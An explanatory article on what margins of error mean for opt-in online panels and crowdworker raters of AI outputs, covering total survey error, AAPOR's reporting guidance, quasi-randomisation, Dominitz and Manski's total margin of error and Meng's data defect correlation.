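# Margins of error and representativeness in opt-in online panels and crowdworker ratings

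## What a margin of error measures, and where online respondents and raters come from

A margin of error is the plus-or-minus figure that pollsters print beside a survey result. It shows how far the result is likely to be from the one they would have got by interviewing everybody, provided they chose whom to interview at random. Many online surveys instead use volunteers, who often respond after seeing an advertisement or joining a rewards site. Most of the people whom AI developers pay to judge language models' answers also volunteered. Whether a margin of error means anything for these groups depends on what goes into its formula.

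### From a random draw to plus or minus 3.1 points

The target population is the group about which a researcher wants to draw a conclusion, such as all adults in the United States or everybody who uses a particular chatbot. A probability sample is one in which every member of that population had a known, non-zero chance of selection. The simplest kind is the simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance, as when drawing names from a hat. Bailey and Brick (2024) base their definition on these selection probabilities in *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys*, a brief for a US government research office. People's opinions are treated as fixed, and only the choice of whom to ask is random. Because the researcher sets the chances of selection, they can calculate how much the result would vary from one sample to another.

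If a pollster drew 1,000 people, recorded the share who approve of the government, put everyone back and repeated this many thousands of times, the shares would differ a little. The spread of all possible results is the sampling distribution. Its standard deviation (the typical distance of a result from the average) is the standard error.

The standard error of a share follows in a few steps. Code each answer as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let p be the true share of yes answers in the population. One randomly drawn answer then has an average of p and a variance, or average squared distance from p, of p(1 − p). The variances of independent draws add up, and dividing their total by n to get a share divides the variance by n squared, so the share in a sample of n people has variance p(1 − p)/n. Its square root is the standard error. With more than a few dozen people and a share that isn't close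 to 0 or 100 percent, the sampling distribution is near enough to a bell curve, where 95 percent of results lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. Hence:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 1,000 people and a share of 50 percent, p(1 − p)/n is 0.25/1,000, or 0.00025. The square root is 0.0158, and 1.96 times that is 0.031, which is plus or minus 3.1 percentage points. (Strictly, nobody gets interviewed twice, so the draws are not quite independent. For 1,000 people out of many millions the correction is too small to matter, which is also why the size of the population does not appear in the formula.)

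The 95 percent interval runs from one margin of error below the estimate to one margin above it. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval*, a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), gives the example of a governor with 58 percent approval and a 3-point margin, which makes the interval 55 to 61 percent. The 95 percent means that about 95 in 100 surveys run this way produce an interval that contains the true value. Nobody can tell from a single survey whether its interval is one of them.

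Pollsters usually quote the margin for a share of 50 percent, where it is largest. For a share of 10 percent, a sample of 1,000 people has a margin of 1.9 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so adding people reduces it less as the sample grows. For a share of 50 percent, the margin is 9.8 points with 100 people, 3.1 with 1,000, 2.2 with 2,000 and 1.0 with 10,000. The margin for a subgroup depends on the subgroup's own size, and AAPOR calculates 6.9 points for 200 Hispanic respondents within a survey of 1,000. In a two-way race, the margin on the lead is twice the margin on either share, because every point one candidate gains is a point the other loses.

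### Scatter and bias

All of this concerns sampling error, the difference between a sample estimate and the population value that arises because the sample includes only some of the population. Sampling error can fall on either side of the true value, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Bias recurs in the same direction however often someone repeats the survey, and a larger sample does not shrink it. *TED-On* (2019), which applies survey researchers' ideas about error to data from online platforms, uses "error" for any gap between the obtained value and the true one, and "bias" only for systematic error.

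Suppose 50 percent of a population holds some view, but the sort of people who take the survey hold it more often, so repeated surveys average 60 percent. If the margin of error is 3 points, about 95 percent of the estimates will fall between 57 and 63, which is 7 to 13 points too high. The interval would include the true 50 percent only if the estimate were 53 or lower, which should happen in two or three surveys per million. The "95 percent" interval would therefore almost always miss the true value, but it would look the same as one from a survey whose intervals are right 95 percent of the time.

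A bigger sample doesn't help much. The average squared error of an estimate equals its squared bias plus its variance. Here the bias is 10 points and the standard error is about 1.5, so the typical total error, the square root of the sum, is 10.1 points. Quadrupling the number of respondents halves the reported margin of error but only reduces the total error to 10.0 points.

### The errors that the formula leaves out

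Survey methodologists group the sources of error in a survey under the name total survey error. Groves and Lyberg (2010) recount in *Total survey error* that the framework arose early in the history of sample surveys, to deal with the gaps between the conditions under which a probability sample gives unbiased estimates and those of actual surveys. The framework covers representation, which is how well the respondents reflect the target population, and measurement, which is how well their answers capture what the researcher wanted to know.

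*balance* (2023), a paper documenting a software package for adjusting biased samples, describes in order several stages at which representation can go wrong. A researcher starts with a sampling frame, the list from which to draw, and coverage error arises where this list differs from the target population. Sampling error arises because the researcher draws only some of the people on the list, and this is the error that the margin of error measures. Then some of the selected people don't answer, which can cause nonresponse error.

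Coverage error equals the missing group's share of the population multiplied by the difference in results between people on the list and people off it. Bailey and Brick cite a figure of 5 percent for American adults who do not use the internet. If 60 percent of internet users had seen a doctor by video and only 20 percent of other adults had (invented figures), a perfect online survey would give 60 percent when the true figure was 58. The margin-of-error formula does not include that 2-point error.

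The same arithmetic applies to nonresponse, but the missing group is much larger. Bailey and Brick report that high-profile political polls often have response rates of 1 or 2 percent, and Bailey's half of the brief distinguishes contacting a random sample from obtaining one. His example is a poll by the Pew Research Center, a highly regarded US research organisation, which had contacted people at random. Young people's share of the respondents was 10 points too low, the share of people over 65 was 10 points too high, and the share of people with postgraduate degrees was 12 points too high. A true random sample would almost never be this unbalanced. Pollsters correct such imbalances by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches known population totals. But respondents may also differ from nonrespondents on things for which no totals exist.

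Measurement error would remain even if everyone answered. People misread questions, forget, or answer less than truthfully. Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) mentions that people feel social pressure to say they will vote, even though about a third of eligible Americans do not vote in presidential elections.

Elections allow a check on total error because the true value becomes known. In *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, Morris compared 10,443 American general-election polls from 1998 to 2025 with the certified results, using the doubled margin of error that applies to a candidate's lead. About 23 percent missed by more than that margin, where sampling error alone would produce 5 percent. Some of the excess comes from voters who decided late and from wrong guesses about turnout, problems that most surveys don't have, so the figure probably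 overstates the error in an ordinary opinion poll. Still, Pew Research Center draws a similar rule of thumb from several other studies, that average total error is closer to twice what the usual margin implies.

Pollsters publish a number for only one component of error, mostly because it is the one they can calculate from the design and the sample size. Groves and Lyberg note that researchers can in principle design a survey to estimate the other components, but that doing so is burdensome and most surveys don't. AAPOR goes further and says that a poll has no measurable overall margin of error. It also restricts the ordinary margin to probability samples, which excludes opt-in surveys.

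### How people get into an online sample

"Online survey" describes how people answer, and leaves open how anyone found them. On that point the differences are large.

A probability-based panel is a standing group of people who take online surveys from time to time and whose recruitment began with random sampling. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* describes the usual American method. The panel company draws random households from the postal service's near-complete list of residential addresses and invites someone in each, by mail, to join. The company knows each address's chance of selection but not the chance that an invited person will join or keep answering, so the theory of random sampling covers only the selection of addresses.

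An opt-in sample consists of volunteers whose chance of selection is unknown, which is why it is also called a nonprobability sample. Panel companies recruit them through advertisements on social media and search engines and through websites that offer rewards, and some people enrol on their own. Recruits fill in a profile, which the company uses to pick people for particular surveys. It may set quotas, such as a fixed number of women aged 18 to 29. Some vendors also use matching. According to an earlier Pew Research Center study, the vendor takes a subsample of a large probability survey and looks in its own panel for a close counterpart to each person in it. Quotas and matching can make the sample resemble the population on the chosen traits, but the vendor is still choosing only from volunteers.

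The pool often combines respondents from several companies. Marketplaces, also called aggregators, draw on many suppliers, and routing software can send a person who doesn't fit one survey straight to another. One of the opt-in samples that Pew Research Center tested came entirely from a marketplace; another took about three-fifths of its people from a single panel and the rest from three aggregators. In "river" samples, a website intercepts visitors and asks them to take a one-off survey. Enns and Rothschild (2023), in *Do You Know Where Your Survey Data Comes From?*, report that many prominent survey firms outsource recruitment and leave researchers unsure where their respondents came from. Both work for a firm that sells surveys with a promise never to outsource, so they have a commercial interest in this claim, but Bailey and Brick likewise call the selection method of many nonprobability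 samples a proprietary "black box".

On crowdworker platforms, researchers post short paid tasks, and people who want the money take them. The sample therefore depends on who is logged in, who needs the work and who gets to the task first. The best-known platform, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, opened in 2005 and at one time had more than 500,000 workers signed up. Kauffman (2026), who relied on it as a full-time job, lists surveys, AI training and content moderation among its tasks in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*. Amazon set 30 September 2026 as the platform's closing date, and according to Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* (2026), many workers had already moved to rivals.

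One of those rivals, Prolific, advertises the same pool of participants for "training AI models" and "running behavioral research", so the same person may answer a political scientist's questionnaire and compare chatbot replies. Prolific says in *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* that it verifies identity and runs more than 110 pre-screening checks before anyone reaches a study. If they work, these checks establish that a participant is a real person who fits the stated criteria, but they don't give everyone else in the target population a chance of being included.

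AI companies now tend to use specialised vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI for their own models, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk* (2026). These vendors supply contracted raters chosen for their expertise. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes coders, lawyers, bankers and journalists who apply online, sit a video interview with an AI avatar and then grade model outputs under time pressure. Mercor, one of the brokers, claims to accept 1 to 2 percent of applicants. Selection this strict may well produce better judgements of legal or medical answers, but the resulting sample is far from random, because people first select themselves by applying and the firm then selects among them.

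### What raters do

A rater, also called an annotator, labeller or crowdworker, is anyone who judges AI outputs. In the typical procedure, a researcher collects items (prompts, responses or whole conversations), writes instructions, and shows each item to one or more raters, who record a judgement. The researcher then combines the judgements, usually by averaging them or taking a majority vote.

Developers use the results in three main ways. The first is scoring, in which raters mark a response, for example from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the average becomes the model's grade. The second is flagging harm, in which raters decide whether a response is abusive or gives dangerous instructions, and the developer reports the share flagged. The third is preference comparison, in which a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus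 4.8, as ConductAtlas quotes it, says that the company engages workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave.

Preference comparisons matter beyond evaluation because developers train on them. They first fit a reward model, a model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number as a score. In the standard setup, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

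P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give 50 percent, and a gap of 1 gives about 73 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If 70 out of 100 raters preferred A, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85. Often a pair gets only one judgement, so the reward model has to be fitted across many similar pairs. The developer then trains a language model to write responses that earn high scores. The language model's training target therefore depends partly on the share of raters who preferred each response, among whichever raters took the job, and a pollster would quote a margin of error for that kind of share.

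A rating study also differs from an opinion poll in that the items being rated are usually a sample too. A poll asks everyone about the same governor because the pollster wants to know about that governor. A developer who has 1,000 people judge 20 prompts usually wants to know about all the prompts that users might type, not just those 20. The choice of prompts therefore adds its own sampling error, which the formula for 1,000 people does not include. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses a statistical model to divide the variation in labels into parts due to the item, the rater and the circumstances in which the rater worked.

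## Whether a margin of error can be stated for an opt-in sample

The margin-of-error formula gives plus or minus 3.1 points for a sample of 1,000 volunteers. It uses only the number of respondents and their answers, so the calculation is the same whether a pollster drew them from a list of addresses or they clicked on an advertisement. The dispute is about whether the result means anything for an opt-in sample.

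The argument against stating a margin of error for an opt-in sample has two premises. The first is that a margin of error describes how estimates vary over repeated random draws with known chances of selection, since the formula is derived only from that process. The second is that an opt-in sample is not drawn this way, and that some of the population had no chance of entering it. If both premises are true, there are no repeated draws for the margin to describe. Gallup, a polling company that uses opt-in panels itself, accepts this conclusion and writes that such panels "violate the statistical assumptions necessary to calculate traditional standard errors".

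If a vendor draws 1,000 people at random from its own panel of 500,000 and all of them respond, a margin of error of 3.1 points is correct, but only for the share among those 500,000 members. That is rarely the population clients want to know about.

### Two ways to supply the missing randomness

Statisticians have two replies that are more serious, and both rely on a source of randomness other than random sampling. *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample* (Zhang, 2018) sets out the assumptions each one requires.

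Model-based inference, also known as the superpopulation approach, treats the answers as random instead of the selection of the sample. The statistician assumes a model of how people answer, for example that every adult over 50 has the same probability of saying yes, fits it to the people who took part, and uses it to predict everybody else's answers. The uncertainty comes from the randomness in the model, so the sample doesn't need to be drawn at random. This works only if the model is right for the whole population and selection is "non-informative", which means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who took part answer like those who didn't.

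Quasi-randomisation treats people's answers as fixed and their participation as a random event with an unknown probability. The researcher estimates that probability by comparing the volunteers with a reference sample, usually a probability sample, and then weights each volunteer by one divided by their estimated probability. The method assumes that everyone in the population had some chance of taking part and that this chance depended only on the recorded characteristics. In practice, both samples must also have recorded the same characteristics, a requirement that *Review of Quasi-Randomization Approaches for Estimation from Non-probability Samples* (2023) stresses.

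An invented example shows how the two approaches can give the same estimate. A population has a million adults, half of them under 50. A survey attracts 800 younger and 200 older volunteers, and 60 percent of the younger and 30 percent of the older ones say yes, so the raw share is 54 percent. Under quasi-randomisation, a younger adult's estimated chance of taking part is 800 in 500,000, so each younger volunteer stands for 625 people. Each older one stands for 2,500. The 480 younger and 60 older people who said yes therefore represent 300,000 and 150,000 adults, or 45 percent of the population. Under the model-based approach, the statistician predicts that 60 percent of all younger adults and 30 percent of all older adults would say yes, which also gives 45 percent. The 95 percent margin of error is about plus or minus 3.6 points.

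Now suppose that only 20 percent of the older adults who stayed away would have said yes, because older people who join survey panels are unusual. The true share is then 40 percent, which is outside the interval of 41.4 to 48.6. The data would not reveal this error because they include no answers from people who stayed away. Zhang makes the general point that it may be impossible to verify the required conditions from the data that produced the estimate.

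The advantage of quasi-randomisation is that a single set of participation chances works for every question in the survey, while a model of the answers has to be rebuilt for each one. But it can't account for people who could never have taken part unless the researcher assumes that they resemble somebody who did volunteer. Their chance of taking part is zero, so a weight of one divided by that chance is undefined. "Doubly robust" methods combine the two models and give the right answer in large samples if either is correct, provided both use the same characteristics. Zhang doubts that the same characteristics will explain both who takes part and how they answer, particularly across different questions. He suggests adding a probability sample whose members are asked the question of interest. This sample can be much smaller when a large volunteer sample already exists.

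Both replies produce an interval with a definite meaning, but only by replacing the known selection mechanism with an assumed one. The result is best called a modelled margin of error, meaning an interval for an opt-in sample that holds only if a stated model of selection is correct. When that model is wrong, the interval is usually too narrow as well as in the wrong place. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives the same warning about test datasets used to estimate an AI model's accuracy. The problem is worse there because no census or high-quality random sample exists to show how the test data differ from the world.

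### AAPOR's position from 2010 to 2026

AAPOR at first rejected margins of error for opt-in samples but now allows them under conditions. *AAPOR Report on Online Panels* (Baker, Blumberg and colleagues, 2010), from its first task force on the subject, advised researchers to avoid volunteer panels when they want accurate estimates of population values. The task force saw "no generally accepted theoretical basis" for projecting such results to the general population, according to Research Live's *AAPOR sounds note of caution over non-probability online panels*. In a conference talk, *Opt-in Online Research*, Langer (2026), the head of a polling firm, quotes the report's judgment that reporting a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample is "misleading".

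One member of the task force, Doug Rivers of Stanford University, asked his colleagues to take his name off the report because he disagreed with its conclusions. Rivers had proposed a version of sample matching in 2007, which Zhang classes as model-based inference, so he may well have thought that a theoretical basis existed.

By the 2012 presidential election, some online pollsters had begun to report a "credibility interval" instead of a margin of error. The term comes from Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst starts with a prior (what they expect and how firmly they expect it) and updates it with the survey's answers. AAPOR's *Understanding a "credibility interval"* (2012) gives the example of a poll with Mitt Romney at 47 percent and a credibility interval of 3 points. If the model is right, there is a 95 percent chance that the true figure lies between 44 and 50. An ordinary confidence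 interval doesn't allow that statement, because its 95 percent refers to how often the procedure would produce an interval containing the true figure over many surveys.

The choice of prior changes the interval. A survey might put a candidate at 47 percent with a standard error of 1.5 points, while a pollster expects 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 2 points, based on earlier polls. Combining the two, weighting each by the inverse of its variance, gives 48.1 percent plus or minus 2.4. A pollster who also expected 50 percent, but with a standard deviation of 10 points, would report 47.1 percent plus or minus 2.9 from the same answers. The first interval is narrower only because its prior is stronger.

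AAPOR called the method an appropriate use of statistical models but told the public not to rely on it as they would on a margin of sampling error, because the model is not easy to validate. It still held that opt-in polls could not have valid margins of sampling error. A second task force report (AAPOR, 2013) reviewed matching and statistical adjustments and had separate sections on precision. In 2015 AAPOR changed its code of ethics to let researchers report a measure of precision for a nonprobability sample if they described in detail how they had specified the model, validated its assumptions and calculated the measure.

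### The four methods in the 2016 guidance

AAPOR's non-binding *Guidance on Reporting Precision for Nonprobability Samples* explains how to comply. It covers four common ways of calculating the interval and gives model wording for each.

Many survey statisticians prefer resampling methods, the best known of which is the bootstrap. The researcher draws a new sample from the respondents, putting each person back after drawing them, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. They then recalculate the weights and the result, and repeat the process perhaps 500 times. The standard deviation of the results is used as the standard error. The method is attractive because it includes the extra variation that weighting causes, which the simple formula leaves out.

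The bootstrap can still understate the error, for reasons AAPOR gives in a technical note. It mimics sampling only if each resample relates to the respondents as the respondents relate to the population, and no stable design links volunteers to the population. The researcher also knows little about the people who never joined, and so leaves out adjustments that a probability survey would repeat for each resample, along with the variation they add. And if people join for reasons connected with the topic, the volunteers will be more alike than the population is, which makes the resamples too alike. If half the population holds a view but 80 percent of volunteers do, the bootstrap margin for 1,000 volunteers is about 2.5 points, compared with 3.1 for a random sample of the population, even though the volunteer estimate is 30 points too high.

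A researcher who uses a Bayesian interval instead must explain where the prior came from, what else went into the model and how they checked its fit. In the guidance's example, the prior comes from five national polls taken in April 2016, so the interval depends partly on how good those polls were.

Taylor series linearization is the default method for estimating variance in several statistical packages. A weighted share is the total weight of the people who said yes divided by the total weight of all respondents. Both totals vary from sample to sample, which makes the variance of the ratio awkward to calculate, so the software calculates the variance of a straight-line approximation instead. The method was developed for samples with a known design, so for a volunteer sample the researcher has to assume one, such as a simple random sample.

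The last method is the ordinary formula, with or without a multiplier for unequal weights. AAPOR notes that without the multiplier, the formula gives too small a margin of error for many if not most surveys, including those with random samples.

These methods differ in how they calculate scatter, but every model statement includes the assumption that the weighted estimates are approximately unbiased because the weights correct any difference between sample and population on the key outcomes. This is the non-informative selection that Zhang describes. The researcher then ends the statement either by referring to a study that checked results against known figures or with the sentence "No analysis was conducted to validate that assertion." AAPOR adds that such checks are quite rare for any kind of survey. A pollster can therefore follow the guidance by admitting that they did not validate the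 assumption, which seems a weaker standard than the Code's phrase about validating assumptions. They may also decline to give any measure of precision.

Members have amended the Code since, most recently in June 2026. AAPOR (2026), in a summary for voters, listed "updated requirements" on precision for nonprobability samples among the changes, most of which dealt with artificial intelligence. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (AAPOR, 2026) keeps the condition about describing and validating the model. Anyone who doesn't meet it must state that they selected the sample with a nonprobability method, that they provide no measure of precision, and what this may mean for inference. A related rule covers human coders who classify content, probably the nearest thing in the Code to people who rate chatbot answers. The rule calls for the number of coders and whether the researchers calculated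 how well the coders agreed, but doesn't mention a margin of error.

AAPOR has not updated its terminology to match its rules. Its explainer for the public still rules out a margin of sampling error for opt-in surveys, while its guidance gives opt-in researchers an example paragraph that begins "The margin of error reported for this survey". The two are compatible if the second means a modelled margin, but a newspaper reader has no way of knowing that.

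### What pollsters print

Large survey organisations handle this differently. The research organisation NORC conducts AP VoteCast, an election survey for the Associated Press that combines a probability sample with volunteers. Its methodologists, as Langer quotes them, concede that statisticians have not agreed on how to calculate a margin of error for nonprobability samples. But they calculate one from the variability of the estimates and of the weights, and state that after calibration (adjusting the weights to match outside figures) the volunteer sample "yields approximately unbiased estimates". NORC (2025) uses similar language for another combined sample and tells analysts that standard methods are "reasonable".

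Langer quotes researchers at CHIP50, a university project that surveys all 50 states, as calling significance tests and confidence intervals "technically inappropriate" for nonprobability samples but saying they follow common practice and use them anyway. Gallup, describing its general approach rather than a particular survey, recommends alternatives such as Bayesian models and refers readers to AAPOR's guidelines, but cautions that such intervals have limited value. It also objects that the label "online, representative sample" is too vague for readers to interpret.

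CHIP50 is the most candid about theory, but its wording doesn't help readers judge how wrong the interval might be. The VoteCast statement explains more about the calculation, but it presents approximate unbiasedness as a fact. This is an assumption that everything else depends on, and under the 2016 guidance researchers should label it as one. Langer's own advice is to avoid unsupported claims of a calculable margin for opt-in samples.

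### Probability polls also rest on a model

The most damaging objection to all this concerns the surveys that are allowed to report a margin. In *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, Enns and Marshall (2026) report current response rates of about 1.6 to 3.4 percent for the most rigorous American probability surveys. They work for a firm that sells both probability and opt-in samples, though the response rates come from other organisations' published figures. They argue that a margin of error holds only if the 2 or 3 people in 100 who respond are, on average, like the 97 or 98 who don't, which they find very hard to believe. They quote the political scientist Michael Bailey, who writes in *Polling at a Crossroads* that the random-sampling paradigm "has begun to show its age".

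A person's chance of ending up in a probability survey is their chance of being invited multiplied by their chance of responding, and the pollster knows only the first. If 3 percent of one group respond and 1 percent of another, members of the first group are three times as likely to be in the sample. The pollster can correct for this only if they have measured something on which the groups differ. Zhang notes that survey statisticians first took up quasi-randomisation to deal with nonresponse, by treating response as a second stage of selection with unknown probabilities. A pollster with a 2 percent response rate is therefore already relying on quasi-randomisation, as opt-in researchers do.

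Enns and Marshall also offer evidence that the assumption fails in practice. Among 355 surveys of likely voters from the last two months of the 2020 campaign, all 81 with probability samples overestimated Joe Biden's share of the vote. If sampling error were the only cause, some would have underestimated it. Late changes of mind can also push every poll in the same direction, so the 2020 American National Election Study, an academic survey with a response rate of 36.7 percent, is probably better evidence. Tyler and colleagues, whom Enns and Marshall cite, found that Donald Trump's supporters were less likely to respond to it. AAPOR's 2012 statement had already said that ordinary margins are accurate only to the extent that the assumed models of sampling and nonresponse are correct, and AAPOR also recommended its 2016 disclosures to probability pollsters with high nonresponse.

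Defenders of probability sampling reply that random contact still determines who could have been reached. Gallup's version of this argument is that every member of the target population has a chance of being selected and given the opportunity to take part. The pollster knows each person's chance of being contacted and has to model only their chance of responding. The pollster also has a list of the people who didn't respond, and can compare their neighbourhoods with those of respondents, or offer some of the refusers more money and see whether their answers differ. An opt-in vendor has no list of the people who never saw its advertisement. Enns and Marshall grant that some members of the population have no chance of entering a nonprobability sample.

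The reply is weaker than it sounds, because somebody who throws away every survey invitation has no chance of entering a probability sample either, and with response rates of 2 percent there may be many such people. Random contact does give the pollster a better starting point and more ways to check their model, which is a reason to trust a well-run probability survey more. The objection, if it succeeds, shows that the probability pollster's margin of 3.1 points also depends on a model, but it doesn't justify the opt-in margin.

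Some probability pollsters agree that the published figure is too small. Kennedy (2024), in *Building Trust Through More Realistic Expectations*, cites an AAPOR task force which found that 55 percent of the 2020 polls it examined missed by more than their stated margin. She discusses doubling the margin, which Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman proposed based on more than 4,000 state-level polls. She and three colleagues are working on a version for a wider range of questions and survey designs. Such a margin is based on past errors and does not require a random sample, so in principle researchers could build one for opt-in surveys too. They would need true values to compare the surveys with, and some confidence that the next survey will err about as much as previous ones did, even on questions whose answers nobody can check.

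### The total margin of error

Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, start from what the pollster doesn't know. In a two-candidate race, let r be the response rate and m the share of respondents who support one candidate. Then:

share in the population = r × m + (1 − r) × (share among nonrespondents)

The poll gives r and m but no information about the last term, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Even with unlimited respondents, the population share could therefore lie anywhere between r × m and r × m + (1 − r).

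They illustrate this with a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. The callers tried more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532, a response rate of about 1.36 percent. Among those who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4 percent chose Trump. The lower bound on Trump's share assumes that every nonrespondent supported Biden, and is 0.0136 × 0.544, or 0.7 percent. The upper bound assumes that they all supported Trump, which adds the 98.64 percent who didn't respond and brings the total to 99.4 percent.

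If the pollster has to give a single figure and wants to limit the worst possible error, the best choice is roughly the middle of that range, here 50.1 percent. Dominitz and Manski define the total margin of error as the square root of the largest possible average squared error, counting both scatter and bias. With N respondents, the midpoint estimate has:

total margin of error = ½ × √(r²/N + (1 − r)²)

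For this poll the total margin is 49.3 points, compared with the published margin of 2.8. (The published figure includes the multiplier of 1.96 and the total margin doesn't, but that makes no difference with a gap this large.) Almost all of the 49.3 points come from the second term, which is bias and so doesn't shrink as N grows.

A range from 1 to 99 percent is useless, and nobody believes that all the nonrespondents support one candidate. Dominitz and Manski therefore let the pollster limit how far nonrespondents may differ from respondents, and calculate the bounds from that limit. If the pollster assumes that Trump's share among nonrespondents was within 10 points of the 54.4 percent among respondents, the bounds become 44.5 and 64.3 percent, or 9.9 points on either side of the estimate. With a limit of 3 points, they are 3.0 points on either side. When hardly anyone responds, the possible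 bias is almost equal to the largest difference the pollster allows between respondents and nonrespondents.

An opt-in survey has no response rate in this sense, because it has no equivalent of the 113,000 voters whom the callers tried. But 1,000 volunteers are such a small part of any national population that r is practically zero, and the worst case is 50 points. The limited version still works. If 54 percent of volunteers approve of something, and a reader thinks the rest of the population might differ from them by up to 10 points, the true figure lies between 44 and 64 percent, before allowing for scatter. The 10 points are harder to justify for an opt-in survey, because the researcher has to look outside the survey for any sign of how different the missing people are, whereas a probability pollster can at least go back to some of the people who refused and ask them. The same calculation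 applies to 1,000 crowdworkers who judge a chatbot's answers on behalf of its users.

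## Selection bias, sample size and what weighting can correct

The error in an estimate from 1,000 volunteers depends mainly on how strongly participation correlates with the answer. If a policy's supporters are more likely than its opponents to join survey panels, the panel will overstate support. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives an exact formula for the resulting error. The formula follows from the definition of an average and needs no assumption about how people entered the sample, so it applies to both random and opt-in samples.

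### The three factors in the error

In a population of N people, n take part in a survey, and f is the fraction n/N. Each person has two values, G and R. G is 1 if they would answer yes and 0 if they would answer no. R is 1 if they take part and 0 if they don't, so the average of R over the population is f.

The share of yes answers in the sample is the number of people who took part and said yes, divided by the number who took part. Dividing both numbers by N doesn't change the result, so the sample share is also the population average of R × G, divided by f. Subtracting the population share gives the error:

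error = (average of R × G) / f − average of G = (average of R × G − f × average of G) / f

The last bracket is the covariance of R and G, which is positive when people who would say yes take part more often than others. A covariance equals the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing that by f leaves √((1 − f)/f). Hence:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

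Here ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between taking part and the answer, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population. For a yes-or-no question, σ is √(p(1 − p)), which never exceeds 0.5.

This can be checked with a population of ten people, five of whom would say yes. Four people take part, and three of them say yes. The sample share is 75 percent and the true share is 50 percent, so the error is 25 percentage points. The average of R × G is 0.3, and subtracting 0.4 × 0.5 leaves a covariance of 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviations of 0.49 and 0.5 gives a correlation of 0.41. The formula then gives 0.41 × 1.22 × 0.5 = 0.25, which matches the error.

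Random sampling reduces error by keeping the correlation ρ small. In a simple random sample, ρ is zero on average, and its typical size is 1/√(N − 1), or about 0.00007 for the 232 million Americans eligible to vote in 2016. When the sample is a small part of the population, the second factor is close to √(N/n). N then cancels when the factors are multiplied, leaving σ/√n, the ordinary standard error. When people choose whether to take part, nothing keeps ρ that small, so N doesn't cancel.

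### How 2.3 million responses can be worth about 400

Meng applied the formula to the 2016 US presidential election. He roughly guessed that all the polls from the last weeks of the campaign together collected the opinions of up to 1 percent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million responses, and he treated them as one large hypothetical sample. He used −0.005 for ρ, a rounded figure from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey that draws most of its respondents from the opt-in panel of the polling company YouGov. The negative value means Donald Trump's voters were less likely than others to take part.

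With f at 0.01, √((1 − f)/f) is √99, or 9.95. If half of all voters support Trump, σ is 0.5, and the error is −0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about −0.025. The sample would underestimate his support by 2.5 percentage points, although the ordinary formula gives a margin of error of 0.06 points for 2.3 million people.

An effective sample size expresses this loss as a number of respondents. It is the size of the simple random sample that would have the same error as the sample in hand, and Meng's version counts both scatter and selection bias. A random sample of m people has an average squared error of σ²/m. Setting this equal to the square of the error above and solving for m gives:

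effective sample size = f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

For Meng's example this is (1/99)/0.000025, or about 400. More than 99.9 percent of the responses add nothing to the accuracy of the estimate.

A correlation of 0.005 can do this, and it looks weak only because hardly anyone takes part. It means that 0.95 percent of Trump's supporters answered the polls, compared with 1.05 percent of everybody else. Such a difference could easily arise if one candidate's supporters trust pollsters a little less. Even with rates of 0.995 and 1.005 percent, the 2.3 million responses would be only as accurate as a random sample of 40,000.

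Size helps when a dataset covers most of the population, because the second factor falls to zero as f approaches 1. Meng compares administrative records that cover 80 percent of the population, without random selection, to a random survey that samples 1 percent and has a 60 percent response rate. The second factor is 0.5 for the records and 12.9 for the survey, so the records are more accurate unless their correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. Covering half the population protects much less against error. With a correlation of 0.05, an estimate from records on 115 million of the 230 million eligible voters would be only as accurate as one from 400 random respondents.

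### Bias in a sample of ordinary size

Most surveys and rating studies have far fewer than a million participants, and for them it is easier to work with the bias in percentage points. Suppose the true share is about 50 percent and volunteers say yes 5 points too often. With 1,000 volunteers, the average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, or 0.05² + 0.25/1,000 = 0.00275. A random sample of m people has an average squared error of 0.25/m, so it matches the volunteers when m is about 91. With 10,000 volunteers, the variance is ten times smaller but the squared bias is the same, so m rises only to about 99. However many people volunteer, m can't exceed 0.25/0.05², or 100.

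| Volunteers | Reported margin of error | Random respondents with the same total error | How often the "95 percent" interval contains the true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 50 | 83 percent |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 91 | 11 percent |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 99 | almost never |

The last column is calculated from the normal distribution. With 1,000 volunteers, the standard error is 1.6 points, so the average estimate is about 3.2 standard errors above the truth. An interval that extends 1.96 standard errors either side of an estimate contains the truth only if the estimate is at least 1.2 standard errors below that average, which happens about 11 percent of the time.

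The bias is 5 points in every row. With 100 volunteers, the interval is wide enough to usually include the true share despite the bias. As the sample grows, the interval narrows around the biased estimate and becomes more likely to miss the true share. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

His election data show the same pattern across states. The 95 percent intervals for Trump's vote contained the actual result only in Washington DC, Hawaii and Vermont, which all had few voters and therefore small samples. In the larger states, the result was many standard errors from the estimate.

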